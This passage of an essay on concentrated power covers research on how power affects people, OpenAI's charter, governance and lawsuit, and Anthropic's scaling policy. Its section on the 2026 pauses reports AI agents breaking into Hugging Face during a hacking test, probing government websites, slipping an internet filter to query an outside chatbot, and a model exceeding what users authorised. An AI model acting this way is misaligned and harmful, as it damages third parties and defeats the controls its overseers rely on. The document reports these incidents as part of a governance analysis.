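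This is the most hopeful result in the field, but the evidence for it is weak. The sample was small, and the students only recalled having power. Bendahan and colleagues doubt that recalling power is the same as holding it, and when they gave students actual power, it corrupted the honest ones too. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, though, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

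*Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (Rus et al., 2010) reports two experiments and a survey in which power made leaders act more on their own beliefs and less on outside cues, such as how well they had performed. Among leaders who thought that a good leader puts the group first, the more powerful ones took less for themselves. Among those who thought otherwise, the more powerful ones took more. On this account, a sole leader could be benevolent, but people would have to choose the right leader, because nothing would correct a bad choice afterwards.

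Outside pressure restrains people of ordinary character. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) tested whether having to explain a decision restrains a leader. In one experiment, 82 business students each led three computer-simulated subordinates they believed were real. Some could fire or reprimand them, while others could only give feedback. Each leader then divided 420 points, which served as lottery tickets for €50 prizes. Half were told beforehand that the experimenter would interview them about their reasons.

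The leaders who could fire people took 149 points on average when they expected no interview and 121 when they did. An equal share would have been 105. The weaker leaders took about 124 either way. The interviewer had no power to punish anyone and had told the students that the amounts did not matter. A survey of 166 British managers found the same pattern in their reports of their own selfish conduct, which may not be truthful.

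In another experiment, Rus asked 203 people to imagine setting their own salary from a budget that also paid their subordinates' bonuses. Powerful managers awarded themselves about €204,000 if the subordinates had no right to comment and about €109,000 if they did. The gap disappeared when the managers first spent a minute imagining how their subordinates felt. The exact amounts mean little because the money was imaginary and the answers varied enormously, but both experiments suggest that mild reminders of other people can restrain someone who holds power over them. A sole leader with unchecked power would owe nobody an explanation and could avoid such reminders.

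Wisse, Rus and colleagues argue in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* that leaders who fear losing their position take its benefits while they can, especially in competitive surroundings. A sole leader whose position was safe would not have that motive, which fits the argument that security makes rulers kinder. But security removes only that motive, and the students who took their followers' money were in no danger of losing their positions.

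### Does power reduce empathy?

Cotton-Barratt expects powerful people to lose touch with how others see things, and a well-known experiment once seemed to confirm this. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked some students to recall having power over someone and others to recall being in someone's power, then asked them all to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Those who recalled having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

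The finding did not replicate in 2016, when Charles Ebersole and his colleagues repeated ten published psychology experiments at 20 universities and online, with about 3,000 people. Recalling power had almost no effect on how people drew the letter. By contrast, in several experiments in 2009, Marianne Schmid Mast and her colleagues found that people with power judged others' feelings more accurately.

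Gerben van Kleef and his colleagues reported in 2008 that students who felt more powerful had less compassion for a partner describing a painful experience. But the researchers measured how powerful the students usually felt instead of assigning them power, so colder people may just tend to feel more powerful.

Fraud has also damaged confidence in this research. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports that powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did, and cheated more themselves. People who thought their power was illegitimate instead judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. One of the paper's three authors was Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data for dozens of papers. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a set of online reading notes, recommends checking anything connected with him, but adds that Joris Lammers, the lead author, says the investigating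 committee cleared this paper.

*Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) proposes a different effect, that feeling powerful makes people surer of what is right and wrong and therefore harsher in punishing. If so, a well-meaning ruler would be less likely to notice his own moral mistakes, a danger 80,000 Hours also fears.

### The Stanford prison experiment

Smithsonian Magazine calls the Stanford prison experiment a vivid illustration of the idea that power corrupts. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison at Stanford University and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners and kept them from sleeping, and several prisoners broke down. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He concluded that the situation had made ordinary people cruel.

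The Stanford prison experiment is weak evidence because Zimbardo's team pushed the guards towards cruelty. Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who went through the recordings and papers, reported in 2019 that the team gave the guards rules and a daily schedule, told them how to make prisoners feel powerless, and urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards thought they were helping to run the experiment on the prisoners. The harshest guard later said he had been playing a part. Zimbardo replied that asking guards to be firm was not asking them to be abusive. But he had no second prison with different instructions, so the experiment can't show what power alone would have done.

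The volunteers may not have been ordinary either. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements for a psychological study, identical except that one mentioned prison life. People who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggression, narcissism and willingness to manipulate others, and lower on empathy.

In 2001, Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a mock prison for the BBC without coaching the guards. The guards were uneasy about their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. The men then tried to govern themselves as equals, but that also broke down, and some were planning a harsher regime when the psychologists ended the study on its eighth day. Neither prison study supports a simple rule that power makes people cruel.

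### Callous and manipulative people in leadership

Experiments assign power at random. In companies and countries, callous people could end up with more of it if they want it more or are better at getting it.

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples in 2019 to see whether people with psychopathic traits, such as callousness, impulsiveness and a readiness to manipulate, are more likely to become leaders. The correlation was about 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group became leaders, that would mean about 53 or 54% of the more psychopathic half did, compared with 46 or 47% of the others. The correlation with being an effective leader was about −0.04. For narcissism, Emily Grijalva and her colleagues found in 2015 a correlation of about 0.16 with becoming a leader and almost none with being an effective one.

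Clinical psychopathy may be more common among managers than in the general population. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 people whom American companies had picked for management training, and about 4% scored above the usual threshold, compared with roughly 1% of the public. That 4% was only eight people, and the companies had not picked the 203 at random. Colleagues rated those with more psychopathic traits as better communicators but worse performers. *No Regard for Those Who Need It* (2018) links such traits in leaders to selfish behaviour, mainly towards followers with low self-esteem.

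Weak correlations could still matter at the very top. If callous people were 15% more likely than others to win each promotion, then after ten promotions they would be about four times as common, relative to everyone else, as at the start. Nobody has measured whether the advantage persists through every promotion, and it might not, because leaders need allies, who might notice their callousness.

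David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worry more about extreme cases. In their 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, they define malevolent people as those high in psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain). They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had such traits, that people like them are unusually likely to seek power, and that advanced technology would let one of them do lasting harm. They recommend research on ways to keep such people out of powerful positions. They also recommend developing tests that people cannot fake, since a manipulative person will lie on a questionnaire.

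Their evidence about dictators comes from biographies by people who already knew what the dictators had done, so it is hard to tell from them whether Stalin was cruel before he had power or became crueller because of it. Tom Davidson makes a related argument about the kind of person who would use AI to seize power. Neither argument requires most leaders to be callous, because one callous leader in the wrong position would be enough.

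### Power that lasts an hour

The laboratory differs from absolute rule in ways that bias the results in both directions.

The stakes in these experiments are small. Leaders in the longer Swiss experiment earned about $59 on average and at most $98. Players in dictator games tend to give a somewhat smaller share when the sums are larger, but no experiment offers anything close to control of a country. Taking a few dollars from a fellow student is a much milder wrong than imprisoning him, so most of the students who took money would probably refuse to imprison anyone.

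The experiments are short, and the followers can do nothing. A leader who holds power for an hour has no time to get used to it, so almost no laboratory study could detect the slow corruption that Cotton-Barratt describes.

Most subjects in these experiments are students, often in business schools. Engel found that students gave less than other people did in dictator games, so these studies may make people look more selfish than they are. Someone who has run a large organisation for years has had more practice than a student at using power, and perhaps at justifying it.

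The subjects also know that a scientist designed the situation, will usually see what they did and can end it at any moment, so their power is never unchecked. Hoffman's players gave half as much once the experimenter could not see their choices, which suggests that people would behave worse if nobody could ever find out. Zimbardo could send the guards home after six days, but nobody could remove a sole AI leader with unchecked power.

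## OpenAI's charter and the fight over who controls the company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in December 2015. They set it up as a non-profit research laboratory, partly to keep any one company from controlling advanced AI. Altman had written to Musk that May that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI is now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its history is a test of whether a founding promise survives once breaking it becomes very profitable.

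### What the founders wrote in 2017

By 2017 the founders expected to need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, far more than donors would give. Their emails from that year are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and some became court exhibits while OpenAI published others in its defence. OpenAI (2024) maintains that Musk agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He registered a company to serve as the for-profit on 15 September.

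On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", or artificial general intelligence, their term for AI that can do most of what people can. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", a line which Futurism quotes. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, and they replied that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

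Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he would have control only at first. Whether or not he meant it, they objected to a structure that would leave everyone relying on his word. Cotton-Barratt makes the same objection to a single dominant AI project. According to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and Brockman also offered to give up their own shares and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable", and admitted that they had been careless about what success would mean for the world.

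They also wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* adds that they questioned why he wanted to be chief executive.

Musk answered the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. Altman told him he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman passed on a similar message. But Brockman's private notes, quoted in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, on FindLaw (2026), show he had other hopes. In September he called this the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars.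 In November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk. OpenAI says Musk took the notes out of context.

The messages suggest that the fear of concentrated power was real, since people who only wanted money would hardly have offered to give up their shares. They also show that this fear can coexist with ambition. Each founder saw the danger in someone else's bid for control, and rejecting Musk's terms also protected what Brockman called "the economics".

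### The promises in the charter

Musk left the board in February 2018, and in April OpenAI published a short charter. Its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve it.

The charter isn't a contract or a law. OpenAI's legal duties came from the non-profit's founding documents, which barred it from operating for anyone's private gain. In the United States, state attorneys general hold charities to their purpose. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust there. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as trustees. In January 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case,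 ruled that he could sue as a donor, though members of the general public still cannot.

This matters most for the broadest promise in the charter, that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has to put someone else's interests ahead of its own, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. The child can sue a bad trustee, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI, so the duty depended on the directors and on the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where the founders incorporated it. OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, although it said in the same sentence that it would need substantial resources.

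OpenAI also committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This clause comes closest to the founders' worry of 2017, but OpenAI did not define "unduly", and the clause is easier to apply to a customer, such as a government that wants to spy on its critics, than to OpenAI itself. No outsider had a right to enforce it, though directors could have refused a sale or fired an executive over it, and employees could have resigned.

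The charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

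OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had the right values, took enough care and was ahead. A company has an incentive to judge its competitors harshly, and it could always claim to be level with them. If Anthropic and OpenAI each thought it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, each might agree that the other was close, but neither would concede that the other would get there first. The rival could not sue, because OpenAI's promise did not name it.

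The clause would also help create a sole leader, because if OpenAI gave its researchers and computers to the project that was ahead, that project would have one fewer competitor and a larger lead. This makes sense if haste is the main danger and the leader can be trusted, but it does nothing to stop one organisation from holding all the power, which is the danger the previous clause addresses. The charter has no provision for holding the winner accountable.

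OpenAI wrote in another clause that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that believes it must lead to do good will have trouble concluding that it should stop.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. This structure was meant to let OpenAI raise money without promising investors all the gains from AGI, which might be enormous.

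The non-profit would get only what remained after investors and staff had received their capped returns, which the January 2026 ruling puts at "north of $250 billion" in total. The ruling also lists what Microsoft could collect.

| Date of agreement | Microsoft's investment | Limit on its return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

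Microsoft's 2023 profit cap might never have restrained it much, because a limit that rises by 20% a year doubles in about four years. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its investment, but the caps in the agreements in the ruling started at 20 times or less. Altman told Musk in 2019 that investors understood they should never expect a profit.

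The non-profit's directors still had legal control of the new company, and Microsoft had no seat on their board. But OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into that company, which had investors. Microsoft also became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's cloud computing.

When Altman described his commercial plans in March 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

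### The board fires Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the non-profit's board (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest.

Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the firing. Many employees believed in Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

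Over that weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, but no merger followed. This may be the closest OpenAI has come to joining a competitor, as the charter envisaged, though the directors were trying to resolve a crisis and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

Altman returned within five days, and of the directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board reported that the dismissal had come from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

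Whether the directors were right about Altman is still disputed. At Musk's trial in 2026, his lawyers cited Altman's dismissal as proof that even OpenAI's board had not trusted him, and OpenAI's side replied that documents and every other important witness supported Altman's account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

The crisis is clearer evidence about who held power at OpenAI. On paper, the directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time for any reason, and they did. But they could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft's computers, and both the staff and Microsoft sided with Altman. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition was the employees and the main investor, not the board. The outcome might have been different if the directors had explained themselves or warned Microsoft beforehand.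 But a formal right to remove a leader is weak if everyone the organisation depends on prefers to keep him.

Advanced AI would change this. A developer whose AI did the research would not need 700 researchers, so they could no longer save or remove a chief executive by threatening to leave, and control of the computers would matter most.

### The restructuring of 2025

Altman discussed taking formal control away from the non-profit in February 2022, when he sent Microsoft plans to address the "challenges" of OpenAI's unusual structure. Investors made the change urgent in late 2024 by putting in $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without caps on profits.

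In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the interests of society as well as its shareholders. The non-profit would have owned shares but lost control. OpenAI said the main reason was its need for capital, since making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. This argument has some force, because a laboratory that ran out of money would have no influence on how others built AGI.

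In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, former employees, law professors and others objected that OpenAI was proposing to remove its legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. They argued that the founders had chosen a non-profit because of this duty. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

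The two attorneys general had unusual leverage, because OpenAI needed them not to oppose the plan. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, described a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiation in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, from the California Attorney General's Office (2025). He said that he had won concessions on the use of charitable assets and on safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The main conditions of the October 2025 agreement were these:

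- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee belonging to the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.

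These conditions are stronger than the charter in one respect, because a public official can take OpenAI to court over them. Not For Private Gain counts 20 requirements that the attorneys general can now enforce. But it also says the restructuring ended the non-profit's right to govern AGI once it exists.

The foundation's control over the company is weak because nearly the same people govern both. The foundation has 11 directors, and until September 2026 all but one also sat on the company's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who did not, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) concedes that this met the minimum requirement but argues that it did not meet the intent. If the company's directors put profit ahead of safety, the foundation could dismiss them only if people who sit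 on both boards voted to remove themselves.

The foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI and it loses money whenever it delays the company's products. It owns about a quarter of the company, a stake that OpenAI's lawyers valued at roughly $200 billion in May 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They cited the figure as evidence that the foundation had benefited from the restructuring, and the money may let it do a great deal of good.

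OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission. In its tax filing for 2023, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it dropped "safely" and the words about financial return. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who noticed the change, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The conditions on safety partly address his concern, since they bind the directors whatever the mission statement contains. But a director told to consider only the mission gets less guidance when the mission is just that AGI should benefit everyone.

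Another safeguard ended in April 2026. Earlier contracts let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to its technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which could have kept the most powerful systems out of an investor's hands. Investor.bg's *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI* (2026) reports that a new agreement removed this clause. The agreement also ended Microsoft's exclusive right to license OpenAI's models, so Microsoft has less control over who can buy them, but it will keep its own access until 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI sooner.

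### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a federal court in California, and he added Microsoft as a defendant that November. At trial he mainly claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning the organization into a closed, profit-seeking business. OpenAI argued that his gifts had not been specific enough to create a trust, that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, and that he was now trying to hold back a competitor to xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023.

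In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the evidence justified a trial. She thought Brockman's notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive, but left that question to a jury. The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong, and OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk maintained that he learned the extent of the change only in 2023, when, by his account, Microsoft's investment removed the limits on profit. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

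Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. By about October, according to a Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq, Gonzalez Rogers had not entered the separate final judgment he needed to appeal at once, and he had not filed an appeal. She had appointed a mediator in July. Musk's remaining claims in the case mostly concern competition law, and she doubts them because competition in AI is so fierce. A separate suit by his companies, over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

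The time limit for suing matters beyond this case because gradual changes can be hard to challenge before it expires. OpenAI moved away from its original form over about eight years, in steps that each looked modest or came with reassurances. An early plaintiff can show little harm, but waiting until the last step may be too late. The only person outside government whom the court allowed to enforce the founding promise was a billionaire who had once asked for control of OpenAI and now competes with it. The lawsuit did make public the founders' emails and notes, which show what they privately thought of one another's motives.

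### The charter in December 2026

OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn it since. Not For Private Gain lists the charter, including the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, among the commitments that survived the restructuring. But OpenAI has largely stopped treating the charter as its guide. Altman published five new principles in April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by them in its public policy agenda that June.

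*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't mention the charter or repeat its promise to stop competing. The closest it comes is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a pause, but it doesn't require OpenAI to give up its place to anyone. The charter's duty to humanity is also gone. Euronews (2026) compares that duty with Altman's statement in the new principles that society needs to contend with each level of AI capability as it arrives, which moves some of the responsibility from OpenAI to everyone else.

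The exception is the promise about power, which Altman strengthened. OpenAI now promises to "resist" AI's potential to consolidate power in a few hands, whereas the charter only committed it to avoid enabling this. Altman also acknowledged that OpenAI is a much larger force than it was and promised to be open about when, how and why its principles change. He did not explain why the promise to assist a rival was missing.

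The promise is still in the charter, and OpenAI could cite it if it ever wanted to merge with a competitor. But the promise is unreliable, because OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, even though Google and Anthropic are now about level with OpenAI.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026, which is the best evidence that it can be careful when care is expensive.

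In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The research group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

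On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported that month. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in the training that prepares its models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after limiting who could use its full hacking abilities.

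On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then began a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

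On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care than its earlier pauses, which came after its agents had already done something wrong, in one case to a company that could complain publicly. This time OpenAI found the fault itself before any customer could be harmed, and gave up a release while its competitors were close behind. But it was under heavy pressure by then. A senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and federal regulators were examining the industry. Altman had also just agreed publicly with a rival's call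 to slow down, so a delay would hurt his reputation less than another incident would. The delay was short too, since OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, near the top of the rankings by mid-November.

A sole leader would be free of some of the pressures that pushed OpenAI both toward and away from caution. It could spend months on a faulty model without losing customers, which gives some support to the argument that a developer without rivals could be more cautious. But it might also have no outside company like Hugging Face to report a break-in, no senator able to demand answers and no reason to fear bad press. We can't tell from OpenAI's pauses how much of its caution would remain without those checks.

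OpenAI has since let outsiders see more of its work. In November it announced that researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. The assessors' presence would make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem, but the arrangement is voluntary and they cannot stop a release.

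### Altman on concentrated power

Altman opens his principles with two possibilities, that a small handful of companies will use and control superintelligence or that people will hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers decentralisation, and wants democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, to settle the key decisions about AI. He also accepts that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

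His remedy is to put very capable AI in as many hands as possible. This would help against some abuses, since people with good AI tools could check what a government tells them or compete with a large firm. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he omits a third possibility, in which many competing providers supply the AI, and that his version lets OpenAI stay at the centre while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. People can use a model on OpenAI's computers only as long as OpenAI permits. In Pettit's sense of freedom, a billion users who depend on one company's permission are still under its power, even if it never refuses them anything.

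Altman is the chief executive of one of the few companies he warns about and sits on both of its boards. He outlasted the directors who dismissed him. He received no shares in the 2025 restructuring, so making more money from OpenAI is not an obvious motive, although some of his other investments do business with it. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman asked him about his political goals, which cannot be determined from his lack of shares or a statement of principles.

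By the standard they applied to Musk, the question is what OpenAI's structure would permit. Altman does not have absolute control of AGI. Nobody has built it, and investors, two attorneys general and close competitors limit what he can do. If OpenAI's lead became decisive, competitors would be the first to stop limiting him, and the attorneys general would be trying to enforce an agreement with a company far more powerful than their offices. OpenAI's principles would not replace these limits, because the company has promised only to be open about changing them.

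## Anthropic's promises and the rules it gives its AI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. Anthropic made a more precise safety promise than any in OpenAI's charter, but withdrew it in 2026 before the company ever had to pause. It has also trained its AI, Claude, on rules against helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power.

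### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, based loosely on the American levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's own models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to be able to protect it from theft by criminals and terrorists. Anthropic could release it only if experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed.

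Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to make models more capable exceeded its ability to apply the safeguards. It planned to run its tests each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and to design the tests to give early warning. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

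Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

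Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This made the promise conditional, but Anthropic still introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

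### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the general promise to pause.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to hold back | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | When it leads and cannot show that it has contained the risk, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not |
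| If competitors are careless | It still holds back, except in an extreme emergency | It may continue |
| The strongest safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic, though it had not yet defined them | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change mainly as a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint achieves little unless the others show it too. If one careful developer stopped and the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends the strongest safeguards, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

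Anthropic (2026) also found its danger thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that they were safe, but a long laboratory trial did not show that they were dangerous either. Governments had moved slowly, and the politics of AI had shifted towards competition between countries. Some of the protection it might need, such as security against the best state hackers, was more than any single company could provide.

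Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old promise also distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without a pause that might last years. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could have stopped the company. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding.

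Williams and Freund, who wrote their assessment for the research institute GovAI, were critical at first. They argued that a company that stopped work would have sent a credible signal that the danger was serious, and that publishing a report calling the danger unacceptable but releasing the model anyway will not cause the same alarm. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some might now weaken theirs. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They ended up more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and partly because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

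Anthropic withdrew its promise when its leaders expected that keeping it might soon become very burdensome. Its reasons may still be true, but a promise that its maker can rewrite is credible only if rewriting it would hurt the maker more than keeping it. The old policy did change what Anthropic did while the burden was bearable. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 safeguards because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but the safeguards remain in force.

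### The promise for a company in the lead

Anthropic retained a promise to pause if it is far ahead. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In the February version, a model counted as highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If both conditions were met, Anthropic would delay development and release until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

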